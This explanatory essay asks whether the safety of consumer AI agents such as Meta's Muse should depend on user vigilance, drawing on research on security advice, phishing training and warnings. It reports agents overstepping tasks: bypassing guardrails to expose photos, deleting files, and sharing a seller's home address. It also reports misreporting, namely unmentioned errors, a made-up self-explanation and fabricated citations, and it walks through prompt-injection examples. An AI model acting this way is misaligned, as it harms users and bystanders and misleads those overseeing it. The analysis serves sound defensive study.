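# Should the safety of consumer AI agents depend on user vigilance?

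## What does it mean for an agent's safety to depend on its user?

A consumer AI agent is an AI system that acts for a private person through that person's accounts or devices, for example by sending messages, browsing the web, buying things or editing files. An ordinary chatbot produces text and leaves the person to decide what to do with it, but an agent runs the same kind of language model in a loop. It picks a step, carries it out and reads the result before picking the next one, so it can keep working while nobody is looking. The companies that offer agents usually give users some part in keeping them safe. Users choose which accounts to connect, answer requests for permission, and can review a record of what the agent did. People disagree about whether users can play that part and whether they should be asked to.

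### What agents do and how they go wrong

Katie Paul of Reuters reported the US release of Muse, Meta's personal agent, on 8 September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and it keeps working after the user closes the app. It pays with a card number generated for each transaction, according to PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* (2026). By October, OpenAI had its own "always on" agents, called dots. Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026) names dots as competition for Muse, and Kantra's *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent* (2026) names Google's Gemini Spark as another rival.

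Such agents can harm their users, or other people, in four main ways.

In the simplest case, nobody means any harm and the agent does the job badly. One Meta employee who tried Muse before release asked it to watch for tickets and other items that sell out quickly. Paul reports that it stopped refreshing the page after about 15 minutes and did not mention other errors. A user who believes the agent is still watching has no reason to check.

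An agent can also do something the person never asked for while carrying out a task they did request. In another internal test that Paul describes, an employee wanted to identify the toys in pictures from a child's birthday party, and the agent bypassed its guardrails and exposed personal iCloud photos. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* cites a post by Summer Yue, who works at Meta. She wrote that an agent had deleted files from her Mac after she gave it access to her email. The agent was built on OpenClaw, the open-source system on which Meta modelled Muse.

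In prompt injection, an attacker places an instruction where an agent will read it. This can work because a language model receives everything as text, including the user's request, the email it has just opened and the product page it is reading. Developers train the model to obey the user and treat the rest as information, but nothing in the text enforces the difference. Suppose someone asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one newsletter contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the latest bank statement to a certain address. The user sees an ordinary newsletter, but the agent also reads the hidden instruction and, if it mistakes this for a command, sends the statement from the user's own account. The attacker doesn't have to steal a password or break in, because the agent already has access.

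Merchants and scammers can deceive an agent with the same kinds of lies that fool people, without any hidden instructions. A shop might take an order and never ship it, or advertise a discount that doesn't exist, and a buyer might pretend to have overpaid and ask for the difference back. The agent follows its user's wishes throughout but acts on a false belief. A single-use card number stops a dishonest shop from charging the same card again, but it doesn't stop the first payment.

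### The keyboard sale

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who reviews consumer technology, let Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listing for a keyboard as an experiment. Muse negotiated with a buyer, agreed to a price that Robb later called "lowball", gave the buyer Robb's address and arranged a pickup while Robb was out and unaware of it.

Constantin (2026), in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, gives a timeline of the evening from a screenshot of Muse's report to Robb. The buyer reached the building at around 9:15pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account sent an automatic reply: "Yep I'm here!" At 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse apologized to the buyer in Robb's name and offered another day. Robb heard about this late that night and told Muse never to agree to a pickup again without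 checking with him.

An agent's account of its own conduct is weak evidence. In a separate dispute the same month, the columnist Jason Aten said Muse had read his private messages without permission, which Meta denied. Reece (2026), in *Muse privacy and trust*, sided mostly with Meta but thought Muse had clearly made up its first explanation of what it had done. The keyboard timeline has better support because the Guardian reviewed messages from the exchange and reported a wait of about 20 minutes, which is consistent with that timeline.

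The argument that followed was about permission. David Singleton, an executive in Meta's AI unit, replied publicly that when Meta had looked into similar reports before, it had consistently found Muse "following direct instructions". That finding was about earlier complaints, not Robb's. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, pointed out at the time that Muse might have overstepped or might have used a permission it already had, and that Singleton's reply didn't settle which. Robb answered that Muse had asked him nothing about the sale until the buyer was already at the building.

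By 20 October the facts were clearer. *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the fullest account. Robb had given Muse his building's address as the pickup location. For Marketplace messages he had chosen "Allow Always", a standing permission that lets Muse take later actions of the same kind without asking again. He expected Muse to check with him before it accepted an offer or arranged a visit. When he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that the permission extended to a reply template containing his address. Singleton concluded that there had been "no breach of privacy controls". EconoTimes is a small outlet and drew partly on the Guardian's work. But *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026), relying on Business Insider, had already reported that Robb entered the address and approved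 automatic replies, so the main facts do not depend on one outlet's reporting.

Both sides, then, were telling the truth. Robb never approved this buyer, this price or this visit, and nobody asked him to. Muse also stayed within what he had allowed. The trouble is that a permission to send messages is in practice a permission to do whatever a message can do, and in a second-hand sale that is nearly everything: accept a price, hand over an address, promise to be at home. Robb took "replies" to mean answers to questions. (The 9:27 message fits neither reading. Nobody grants an agent permission to tell a stranger something false. It was an honest error, sent through a channel that Robb had opened.)

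Meta had promised at launch that Muse would check with people before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. Muse sent a chat reply containing a home address without checking, because the earlier approval covered it. EconoTimes, citing Robb rather than Meta, reports only that the company intends to make the Marketplace permission prompt clearer. Clearer wording might lead the next seller to choose differently, but by itself it would not make Muse ask before giving out an address.

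### Detection, authorisation and loss

People who say that the user is responsible for what an agent does may mean any of three things: that the user should spot when an action is harmful, mistaken or the result of an attack (detection), that the user should decide which actions they want taken (authorisation), or that the user should bear the loss if something goes wrong. The same person does not have to do all three, as the keyboard sale shows.

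To detect the problem, Robb would have had to read the Marketplace conversation as it unfolded, or check his phone during the 23 minutes when the buyer was at the building. The information may well have been there, since Meta says that Muse shows people a complete record of what it has done and plans to do. But he had handed over the listing so that he would not have to read the conversation. Anyone else who had the messages and knew he was out could also have seen that "Yep I'm here!" was false. Another program could have done so too, at least in principle, and one program can check messages for millions of users.

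Authorisation is different because it depends on what the person wants. Some sellers are happy to have buyers come to the door and others would never allow it, and an outsider can't tell from a chat about a keyboard which kind Robb is. But an outsider can recognise that people differ about sharing their home address, and ask. Authorisation can also fail without any carelessness, as it did when the software took Robb's choice to cover more than he had chosen.

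It can be hard to work out afterwards what a person authorised. In the dispute over Aten's messages, Reece, who develops Mac software, wrote test code to see whether an app like Muse could read the Messages database on his own computer. The operating system blocked it, and would do so unless the user had granted a setting called Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the database through another app, the system showed a prompt that he thought Aten would have noticed. Reece concluded that Muse probably had not read the database without permission, but he could not establish what had happened instead.

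Someone bears the loss whether or not they could have prevented it. Robb got a bad rating, and a stranger now had his address. The buyer lost an evening, although he had never given Muse permission to do anything. (Sataua reports that the two later made amends.) For purchases, users are already protected from part of the loss. According to Meta, the payment service Link covers damaged or lost items bought through Muse and guarantees returns on eligible purchases. Meta's description does not make this protection depend on whether the buyer was paying attention. It does not cover the disclosure of an address, and who should pay for that kind of harm is partly a question of liability law.

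Keeping the three apart matters because people often mistake an argument about one for an argument about another. The fact that Robb pressed "Allow Always" is a reasonable starting point for arguing that he authorised what the agent did. It has no bearing on whether he could have caught the false reply in time, and it hardly settles who owes the buyer an apology. Veronica Rivera, who works on security and privacy at Georgia Tech, told Sataua that using an agent is like "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", with the risk depending on which keys. Her comparison describes the choice of access well, but it fits Robb's case less well because the access he gave seemed minor and the trouble came from how the agent interpreted its task. A human helper would probably have phoned him before inviting a stranger round.

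### Where the effort can go

Reducing the harm agents do takes effort from someone. That effort can go into advice, warnings, permission prompts, or protections that work without the user, and these require very different things of the user.

Any advice people get comes before anything has happened. Arntz, who writes for the security company Malwarebytes, tells readers to treat an agent's setup screen "as a security review" and gives them five headings: connected accounts, data access, action permissions, automatic actions, and who can receive what the agent produces. The data heading lists seven kinds of data, from contacts to location, and the action permissions heading lists seven actions. The advice is sound: Arntz suggests a public meeting place for a Marketplace sale and a setting that requires approval before the agent shares anything sensitive, and either would have spared Robb the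 visit. But the setting has to exist, and a reader has to come across the list, understand it, foresee how the permissions will combine in some later situation, and do it again for the next app.

A warning tells the user about a danger and leaves the decision to them. An example would have been a line next to "Allow Always" saying that buyers may receive your address. A warning is better timed than advice because the user sees it while making the choice. But they still have to notice it, believe that it applies to them and know what the safer course is, all while trying to sell a keyboard.

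A permission prompt goes further and stops the agent until the person allows or refuses the action. The person has to understand the action well enough to decide. Meta's executives told Axios that people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Kantra similarly warns that someone who wants an agent in order to avoid busywork will naturally click through its requests. So Meta built Muse to ask less often. A separate program called Sentinel checks what Muse is about to send out. It asks the user only when it finds no existing policy that allows the action, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026).

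Standing permissions make this bearable, but they require the person to imagine, when granting one, every later action it will cover. Before pressing "Allow Always", Robb would have had to think of a low offer, a template with his address in it and a buyer at a quarter past nine. A prompt asking whether to give this buyer the address for a pickup tonight would have needed almost no imagination. But a setting that produced that prompt might also have produced one for every "is this still available?", and he might have been pressing yes without reading by the time the important one came.

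Some protections require no action from the user while the agent is working. Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer in the cloud that keeps it apart from other people's agents, and Meta says that it can use passwords without seeing them. A sandbox like this, or an automated reviewer such as Sentinel, works even when the user is asleep. But such systems block some legitimate tasks, and the user has to trust the company that built them. They also often still depend partly on the user. If Sentinel handled Robb's messages as Meta describes, it let them out because he had allowed them, so the protection depended on how well he understood what a button did.

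### How much could rest on vigilance?

User vigilance is the sustained attention a user needs to notice and stop an agent's harmful actions. It could be the main safeguard, a last layer behind others, or no safeguard at all. Much of the disagreement is about how often people catch a bad action when they get the chance, and how much the built-in protections catch without them. Some of it is about fairness, since even a person who could catch the error may reasonably object to being responsible for catching it.

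The case for making user vigilance the main safeguard is that users know their own affairs, chose the agent and benefit from it, while a company with millions of users cannot know which of them would mind a visitor. Tight built-in limits would also impose one firm's caution on everyone, including people who understand the risk and want the convenience. On this view, Robb was right to tell Muse to check with him in future, and other users should read the permission more closely or, as Sood prefers, not give an agent that sort of decision. But Meta offers Muse as something that works while its user does something else, and having to watch it would defeat much of that purpose.

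Others would keep the user as a last layer of protection. Built-in safeguards would stop most problems, and the user would answer only a few important questions. Meta's design is closer to this than its language about people staying in control suggests. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice president, told Paul that it is "impossible to say that there is never going to be a mistake", which is a reason to keep a person involved, since a person may catch what a program misses. This works only if users pay real attention to those few questions and the company doesn't let the built-in safeguards weaken because users are there as a backup. Someone also has to choose the questions in advance. Meta's examples of sensitive actions were emails and purchases, but the keyboard sale went wrong over a chat message.

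The remaining view is that designers should assume a user who never looks, and should count a protection only if it works for that user. Robb would still decide whether to sell, for how much and where, but the product would not rely on him to catch errors, attacks or frauds. This matches how people use a product that runs with the app closed. The view is harder to apply where authorisation and detection overlap. When the agent asks Robb whether to share his address with a buyer, it is asking for his preference, but the prompt is also his one chance to notice that the buyer's profile looks fake. If designers gave no weight to that chance, the product would need automated judgement good enough to replace his, or would have to refuse a fair number of things that its users want done.

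## What does security advice cost people, and do they follow it?

Advice is the cheapest safeguard a company can offer, since the company writes it only once. But everyone who follows it must spend time and attention on it for as long as it applies. In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, Cormac Herley (2009) worked out how large this burden is and concluded that ignoring security advice is usually sensible.

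### Herley's argument

Herley, who worked at Microsoft Research, looked at the losses and effort involved when people choose weak passwords or click past warnings, behavior that security professionals have often blamed on laziness or ignorance. Victims of an attack lose money and the hours they spend sorting things out, and security advice is meant to reduce those losses. But everyone who follows the advice spends effort on it, often daily, and it benefits only the few whom attackers would otherwise have caught.

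Suppose an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours. The average loss is six minutes per user per year. Even advice that stopped the attack completely would be worth following only if it took each user less than about a second a day.

Let p be the share of users harmed in a year, H the harm to each victim, and Δp the amount by which the advice lowers p. The average benefit to a user is Δp × H, so the advice does net good only if following it for a year costs less than that. Herley thought his profession tested only whether Δp is above zero, a much weaker test that almost any advice passes. If the yearly cost exceeds p × H, the advice costs users more than the attack does, even if it works perfectly.

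Security advice also grows as attackers adapt. Herley traced this for phishing, which uses deceptive messages or websites to trick people into giving away information such as passwords. At first, users had to distrust web addresses made of numbers. Then attackers registered misspelled names such as "paypa1", so users had to look for typos. Then attackers put the real name at the front of a longer address, as in "www.paypal.com.evil.com", so users had to learn that the part that matters is near the end. Each addition was reasonable, but following them all requires users to learn how web addresses work, and even then they can recognise only some bad addresses and can't be sure that any address is good.

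### The phishing calculation

Herley assumed that phishing costs Americans $60 million a year and that 180 million American adults are online. The loss comes to 33 cents per adult a year, or less than three minutes' pay at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Even advice that ended phishing would therefore be worth following only if it took each person less than three minutes a year.

He then did the calculation in terms of time. He estimated that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year, and assumed that each victim loses ten hours dealing with the consequences, while checking web addresses takes each user one minute a day.

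- Average loss to phishing: 0.0037 × 10 hours × 60 = 2.22 minutes per user per year.
- Cost of the advice: 1 minute × 365 = 365 minutes per user per year.

Herley estimated that the checking users are advised to do costs the whole country $15.9 billion a year, about 164 times the $96 million cost of cleaning up the problem. Both figures value people's time at twice the minimum wage.

The wage doesn't affect the ratio, because it multiplies both sides. The result depends on the victim rate, the ten hours of clearing up and the minute a day, and the last two are round numbers that Herley chose for the example. The margin is 164-fold, so his conclusion would hold even if the victim rate and the ten hours were far off. At his victim rate, a minute a day would break even only if clearing up took more than 1,600 hours, most of a working year. If clearing up takes ten hours, phishers would have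 to catch 61% of users every year.

The assumption of a minute a day is easier to dispute. Someone who glances at the address bar only before typing a bank password might spend five seconds a week on it, or 4.3 minutes a year. That is still more than 2.22 minutes, but only about twice as much. The calculation is therefore a strong case against advice that demands constant checking, but a much weaker one against a quick check at the right moment.

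Herley counted mainly time because banks such as Wells Fargo promised to refund stolen money. US rules also capped a customer's liability for an unauthorised transfer at $50 if the customer reported it within two days of discovering it, even if the customer had been careless.

### What the sum leaves out

A person who falls for an attack can harm people who had no say in how careful that person was. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) reports that criminals compromised 9,931 accounts at more than 130 organisations in campaigns in 2022 and 2023, and that the attack on MGM Resorts alone cost an estimated $100 million. MGM's loss exceeds Herley's figure for a year of phishing losses in the whole United States, although his estimate was much older and covered consumers. Skipping the checks may be rational for an employee and still impose a large risk on their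 employer. The buyer who waited outside Matt Robb's building for a keyboard was in the same position as the employer, since he couldn't control how carefully Robb read a permission prompt.

Averages also obscure the largest losses. Herley's figures for losses and victims imply a direct loss of about $90 per victim, but some victims lose their savings. People reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster, as they do when they insure their houses. This weakens Herley's conclusion but doesn't overturn it for phishing, since few people would pay 164 times the expected loss for insurance.

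Herley admitted that nobody knew how many accounts attackers had broken into because of a weak or reused password, so for most password advice he had no rate to put into the formula. Where a rate does exist, it reflects the precautions people already take. A low rate of phishing may mean that phishing is a small problem, or that many people are already careful. In the second case, telling them to stop being careful would raise the rate.

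The calculation shows that ignoring most advice leaves people better off on average. It doesn't show that people ignore advice for that reason, because someone who has never heard of a danger will behave the same way as someone who has weighed it and decided not to act. Herley thought most advice would help those who followed it, and he did not tell people to ignore it. He wanted experts to drop outdated items, rank the rest and aim it at the people most at risk.

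### More advice than anyone can rank

Experts have not managed to rank security advice. In *A Comprehensive Quality Evaluation of Security and Privacy Advice on the Web*, Redmiles, Warford and colleagues (2020) gathered 1,264 online documents and found 374 distinct pieces of advice. The US government alone was the source of 205. The researchers then asked 41 security professionals to judge whether each piece worked, and 1,586 members of the public to judge how practical and readable the advice was.

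The professionals rated 89% of the advice as effective and placed 118 different items among the top five things a user should do. Members of the public placed 146 items in their top three. People found most items fairly practical individually, so Redmiles and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the amount of advice and the lack of priorities. The professionals were also sometimes out of date. All those who rated the advice to change a password only if it has been compromised called it harmful, although the US standards agency NIST had by then endorsed it.

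Part of the disagreement may come from the method. Each professional rated 38 items on average without seeing the full list, and it is easy to put too many items in a top five when they appear one at a time. But a 2014 survey with an open-ended question found similar disagreement. When 231 security experts named the top three pieces of advice they would give someone who wasn't good with technology, they gave 152 different pieces of advice. The most popular was to keep software up to date, which 90 experts named. Some experts said to write passwords down and others said not to.

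The instructions on these lists differ greatly in what they require of people. Turning on automatic updates takes a few minutes and is done once, while "Think before you click" applies to every link a person encounters. Redmiles and colleagues listed "Understand who to trust online" among the advice people found hardest to act on, though every expert who rated it thought it was sound. User vigilance consists almost entirely of following instructions like the last two.

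### Does training change behaviour?

Training should help if people ignore security advice only because nobody has explained it properly. Employers have tested training on a large scale by sending staff fake phishing emails and showing a lesson to anyone who clicks.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed a randomised trial of 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023, drawn from a set of ten. The medical centre randomly divided the employees into five groups. Those in the control group who clicked the link saw an ordinary error page. Those in the other four groups who clicked saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, with content that was either general or about the email they had just fallen for.

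Training helped a little. The trained groups' failure rate was 1.7 percentage points lower on average, and their odds of failing were 9.5% lower after adjusting for differences between the emails. The choice of email mattered far more. A fake message about an Outlook password fooled 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy fooled 30.8%. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once. Ho and colleagues also found no sign that people who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did better than those who had taken it long before.

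More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. They were no more likely to finish on their first visit than on later ones, so boredom with repeated training doesn't explain the low completion rate. Among people assigned the interactive exercise, those who had finished one had 19% lower odds of failing later than those who had not. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because people who finished the static page showed no such gain. That is some evidence, but working through a quiz takes more patience than scrolling to the bottom of a page, so the two groups of finishers may have been different kinds of people.

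Rozema and Davis tested compulsory training, which people could not simply close. Of the 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm who completed their part of the trial, most were given a lecture, with or without interactive exercises. Neither version significantly changed how many people clicked a fake email or reported it. But the untrained group had only 462 people, so the trial is better evidence against a large benefit than against one as small as San Diego's, which it could easily have missed.

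In an earlier trial, the lessons seem to have done harm. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) followed 14,773 employees of a large company for 15 months and found that those who got voluntary training after clicking on a phishing email became more likely to fall for later ones. The training page may have made them feel that the company's IT department was protecting them. A smaller follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found a modest improvement. But according to Ho and colleagues, trained employees in that study did no better than those who got only an email warning of consequences if they failed again, so most of the improvement may have come from the reminder rather than the lessons.

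Better lessons might be more effective. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) examined 17 campaigns of fake phishing emails sent to 19,341 university employees. Of those who clicked one fake email, 20% clicked the next, compared with 9% of those who hadn't. The researchers attribute much of that gap to lasting differences between people, and estimate that the click and the lesson after it raised the chance of clicking the next email by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Lessons that appealed to emotion or made a clear case for reporting suspicious mail could largely remove this effect. However, everyone who clicked saw a lesson, so the study couldn't compare them with untrained clickers. It relied on statistical adjustment, whereas the San Diego trial used random assignment.

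None of these trials involved AI agents, and a click is only the first step towards harm. Employees also differ from people at home, who have more of their own money at stake but no employer to test and remind them. In an office, one alert person can also protect the rest. Lain and colleagues found that staff reports could reveal a new phishing campaign within minutes of its launch, early enough for a security team to act. Someone who notices their own agent misbehaving can protect others only if the company that makes it collects such reports and acts on them.

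### What agent users hear

OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and act in a user's connected apps, lists built-in safeguards, including confirmations before high-impact actions and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on certain sites. OpenAI says these measures don't remove every risk and that it "remains important to monitor ChatGPT agent and exercise care when using it". The same page has instructions for managing scheduled tasks, which people are least likely to be watching.

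OpenAI also suggests disabling apps the agent doesn't need, avoiding sensitive logins and logging out afterwards. Its example of an attack shows how hard monitoring could be. A user asks the agent to pick a restaurant for a group dinner by checking their calendar and recent emails. While researching restaurants, the agent finds a malicious comment with instructions to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to another website. The user has asked the agent to read their email, so they would expect it to open Gmail. They would have to notice that it had opened the wrong message and stop it before it sent the code.

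In October 2025, OpenAI's security chief advised people using agent mode in Atlas, the company's browser, to keep the agent logged out unless it needs their accounts, and in that case to give it "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". Simon Willison, a software developer, worried on his blog that OpenAI's description of its layered defences would create a false sense of security, because an attack that is harder but still possible will eventually succeed. The advice about trusted sites also has a gap, because a trusted site, such as an email inbox, can contain text from strangers.

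Consumer outlets add to the list. In Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* (November 2026), Aaron Painter, who runs the security company Nametag, recommends giving AI read-only access, setting up a separate bank account with a limited balance for it, and turning on real-time alerts. The article also advises users to check their bank's terms on authorised agents and, if something goes wrong, to contact the bank quickly, dispute the charge in writing, cut off the agent's access and take screenshots. Some of this advice conflicts, since an agent with read-only access can't buy anything. Together with Arntz's security review of the setup screen, this gives a conscientious user well over a dozen things to do, and nobody has said which matter most.

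Painter recommends this care because, he says, banks hold customers responsible for purchases made by an agent they have authorised. If he is right, one of Herley's assumptions fails here. Herley could largely ignore stolen money because banks refunded it, but a person whose agent orders the wrong thing may lose money as well as time. That would raise H and make more precautions worthwhile, though it doesn't settle who ought to pay.

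### The price of watching

Herley's method can give a rough estimate of the time it takes to follow OpenAI's instruction to monitor the agent, though every input here is illustrative. Suppose someone gives an agent one ten-minute task a day and watches all of each task. That takes nearly 61 hours a year. If a harmful action takes ten hours to put right, as in Herley's phishing example, an agent that harmed every user once a year would lose each user only ten hours. Watching would save as much time as it takes only if it prevented about six such incidents per user per year.

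Watching can be worth the time when the potential harm is more serious. A loss equivalent to 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work, would justify 61 hours of watching if watching spared 3% of users that loss each year. Whether any agent is that dangerous depends on the product and what it can access. Someone who believed their own agent was that dangerous would do better to disconnect it from their savings than to watch it.

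If OpenAI's watch mode applied to one task in twenty, the time each user spends watching would fall to about three hours a year. Preventing a ten-hour problem for 30% of users each year would save as much time as the watching takes. Reading the agent's record for a minute a day would take six hours a year, the same as Herley's estimate for checking web addresses, and would have to prevent a ten-hour problem for 61% of users. By the time users read the record, it would be too late to prevent many problems. A user who finds an unwanted purchase can often return it, but one who finds that the agent gave out their home address can't take it back.

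Painter's separate account compares well with all of these. Suppose it takes an hour to set up. In the first year, it saves users as much time as it takes if it spares one in ten of them a ten-hour problem, and after that it needs only an occasional top-up. It limits how much money a user can lose, whether or not the user is paying attention, though it doesn't stop the agent from buying the wrong thing. A company could also build a spending limit into the agent from the start, so users wouldn't have to find the advice or spend an hour following it.

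## Do warnings change what people do?

Warnings are better timed than advice. Researchers have studied them most closely in web browsers, which show the same few warnings to millions of people and can record what each person does next.

### Browser warnings

In most early laboratory studies, participants clicked past the majority of browser warnings, and by 2013 many security experts thought users would ignore any warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) compared that belief with what people did on their own computers. It examined more than 25 million warnings from the spring and early summer of 2013, using reports from Chrome and Firefox users who shared usage data. Each warning filled the page and stayed until the person went back or clicked through to the site.

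Malware and phishing warnings appeared when a site was on Google's list of dangerous sites. Certificate warnings appeared when the browser could not confirm that it had a secure connection to the real site. People clicked through these shares of the warnings:

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

So people turned back from more than three-quarters of the malware and phishing warnings, but from fewer than a third of Chrome's certificate warnings.

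Accuracy probably explains part of the difference. Google's list was almost never wrong. A certificate warning might mean someone was intercepting the connection, but it might also mean the site's owner had set up the server badly or forgotten to renew the certificate. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which a fifth of the thousand most popular secure sites set off a false warning, so people who dismissed these warnings were often right.

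Frequency alone seems a poorer explanation. Copies of Chrome that showed any malware warnings showed an average of 2.8 in about five weeks, while those that showed any certificate warnings showed 3.7. A few people may have seen far more than the average, but the difference looks too small to explain why people clicked through 23% of malware warnings and 70% of certificate warnings. It probably mattered more that people had learned to expect nothing bad from a certificate warning. These data are observational, though, and the warnings also differed in wording, appearance and the harm they described.

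Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates comes from how often each one repeated its warnings. Firefox stopped warning people about a faulty certificate once they had accepted it, while Chrome warned them on every visit. Suppose someone turns back from one site with a faulty certificate and visits a second such site nine times. Firefox would record one click-through from two warnings (50%), while Chrome would record nine from ten (90%).

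Nearly half of the people who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning did so within 1.5 seconds. People were fastest to click through warnings about the most common type of error. They dismissed 82% of those warnings, compared with 57% of warnings about expired certificates. Akhawe and Felt thought this was a sign of fatigue, although an expired certificate may also be more surprising because the site used to work. People clicked "Help me understand" on only 1.6% of Chrome's certificate warnings.

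### Obeying without understanding

*Improving SSL Warnings* (2015) describes how Felt, Ainslie and colleagues redesigned Chrome's certificate warning so that people would understand the danger or, failing that, turn back anyway. The old text was full of technical phrases such as "security credentials". The new text began "Your connection is not private" and added that attackers might be trying to steal passwords, messages or credit cards. The team also made the button for leaving bright blue and hid the link for continuing behind the word "Advanced".

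Google tested several versions of a Chrome warning on people using pre-release copies of the browser. With the old warning, people turned back 30.9% of the time. New wording in the old layout raised this only to 32.1%, but adding the new layout raised it to 58.3%. After Google released the redesign, the rate among ordinary users who shared their data rose from 37% to 62%. It was still 61% about four months later, so novelty doesn't explain much of the gain.

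The new text barely improved understanding. In a survey, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware on their computer or have their email read by a hacker. With the new text, 49% chose correctly, up from 38% but about what guessing would produce. When asked what a hacker might see if they ignored the warning on Bank of America's website, 18% chose bank statements with either text. Most thought that everything on the list of answers was at risk, including documents on their own computer.

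Google had therefore persuaded many more people to turn back without teaching them why. Some of those people were in no danger, and Felt and colleagues couldn't tell which warnings concerned real attacks. But leaving a web page is usually safe and usually loses the user little, so a browser's designers know which choice to encourage. An agent's designers often don't know this. If Muse had warned Matt Robb before sending his address to the keyboard buyer, stopping would have been the right choice for him, but not for a seller who wanted the buyer to come.

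### Habituation

Even a good warning loses some of its effect when people see it often. Psychologists call this habituation. The brain compares what it sees with its memory of earlier sightings and pays less attention when they match. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments that tracked habituation over days and weeks.

In the first experiment, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days, looking at pictures of computer warnings mixed with pictures of ordinary software. Each warning appeared four times a day. As the warnings repeated, activity fell in the parts of the brain that process images, and people's eyes rested on fewer points. Attention partly recovered overnight but still declined over the week. The decline was smaller for warnings that changed their appearance, for example by turning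 red or jiggling.

Participants in the scanner saw 160 warnings a day, far more than people see in ordinary life, and only had to judge how serious each one looked. The second experiment was more realistic. For three working weeks, 102 students installed and ranked three apps a day on their own Android phones, using an app store that the researchers had built but presented as someone else's. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app required. The researchers had told the students not to install any app whose permissions included charging purchases to their credit card, deleting their photos, recording audio at any time or selling their browsing data. The students had to pass a quiz on this rule, and they risked losing course credit if they reviewed too many forbidden apps.

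The students saw fewer than five permission warnings a day on average. At the start, they refused 87% of the forbidden apps. By the end, the refusal rate had fallen to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing.

These students knew the rule and had a reason to follow it, so ignorance can't explain the decline. Habituation fits the evidence better than a considered judgement that the apps were safe, because students refused more often after a day or more without warnings, and a new colour or animation helped even though it added no information about the risk. Some of the decline may still have been sensible learning, since nothing bad happened to anyone who installed a forbidden app.

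Varying a warning's design slows the decline but doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. More than a third of the warnings in the app store involved a forbidden permission. Real dangers are likely to be much rarer, so people get more practice at saying yes. Suppose an agent takes 20 actions a day, or 7,300 a year, of which five are harmful, and a program flags all five along with 1% of the harmless ones. The user sees 78 warnings a year, and 73 are false. That is only one or two a week, but a user who has dismissed 14 in a row without any trouble has good reason to dismiss the next one.

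### Warnings about the agent itself

A browser warns people about a stranger's website, but with an agent, the danger may come through a tool the user chose and has already trusted with a task. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people would notice when an attacker had turned their agent against them.

They recruited 303 people online, most of them young, university-educated and frequent users of AI. Each person did three tasks with an agent, without knowing that the experiment was about attacks. There were nine tasks in all, and every one contained an attack:

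- A recruiting agent ranked a candidate too highly because of hidden text in a résumé.
- A medical agent reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who wasn't severely depressed.
- A secretary agent copied a note about recent heart surgery from a medical appointment into a flight booking.
- A travel agent added $10 to one company's fare so that a competitor looked cheaper.
- An email agent sent personal information to an attacker and deleted the evidence.
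- A cover-letter agent followed a hidden instruction to spell "University" as "Universität".
- A search agent stopped searching the web and made up its citations.
- A code-review agent misjudged a job applicant's program because of a planted comment.
- A coding assistant recommended a malicious software package.

Li and colleagues gave each participant one of three kinds of warning. The first was a disclaimer at the start of the experiment. The second was an icon and a short caution beside every reply from the agent. The third was an alert that interrupted the work when the agent produced something suspicious, and that the person had to acknowledge before continuing. Afterwards, participants answered whether they had noticed anything unusual. Counting both "yes" and "unsure", these shares noticed something:

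| Warning | Everyone | IT professionals | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| Reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | 18.4% | 21.5% |
| Interrupting alert | 25.0% | 22.2% | 26.5% |

Only 24% of the people who got the disclaimer noticed it, and 2.7% could say what the attack had done. Among people who got the interrupting alert, 17.2% could apparently say what it had done, although Li and colleagues label that figure inconsistently.

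The alert appeared only when there was a problem to find, yet users still reported nothing unusual three-quarters of the time. The alert helped most when checking was easy, raising the share of users who noticed the problem from 9.8% to 50% in the search task and from 6.3% to 40% in the cover-letter task. In the travel and email tasks, where checking took more work, only 15% noticed even with the alert.

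These percentages are rough. Li and colleagues describe three groups of about 100 people each, but their results tables list 183 people with the disclaimer and 60 with each of the other warnings. With groups of 60, the difference between 20% and 25% could easily be due to chance. Every task also contained an attack, so the study didn't measure how many people would have called a properly working agent "unusual".

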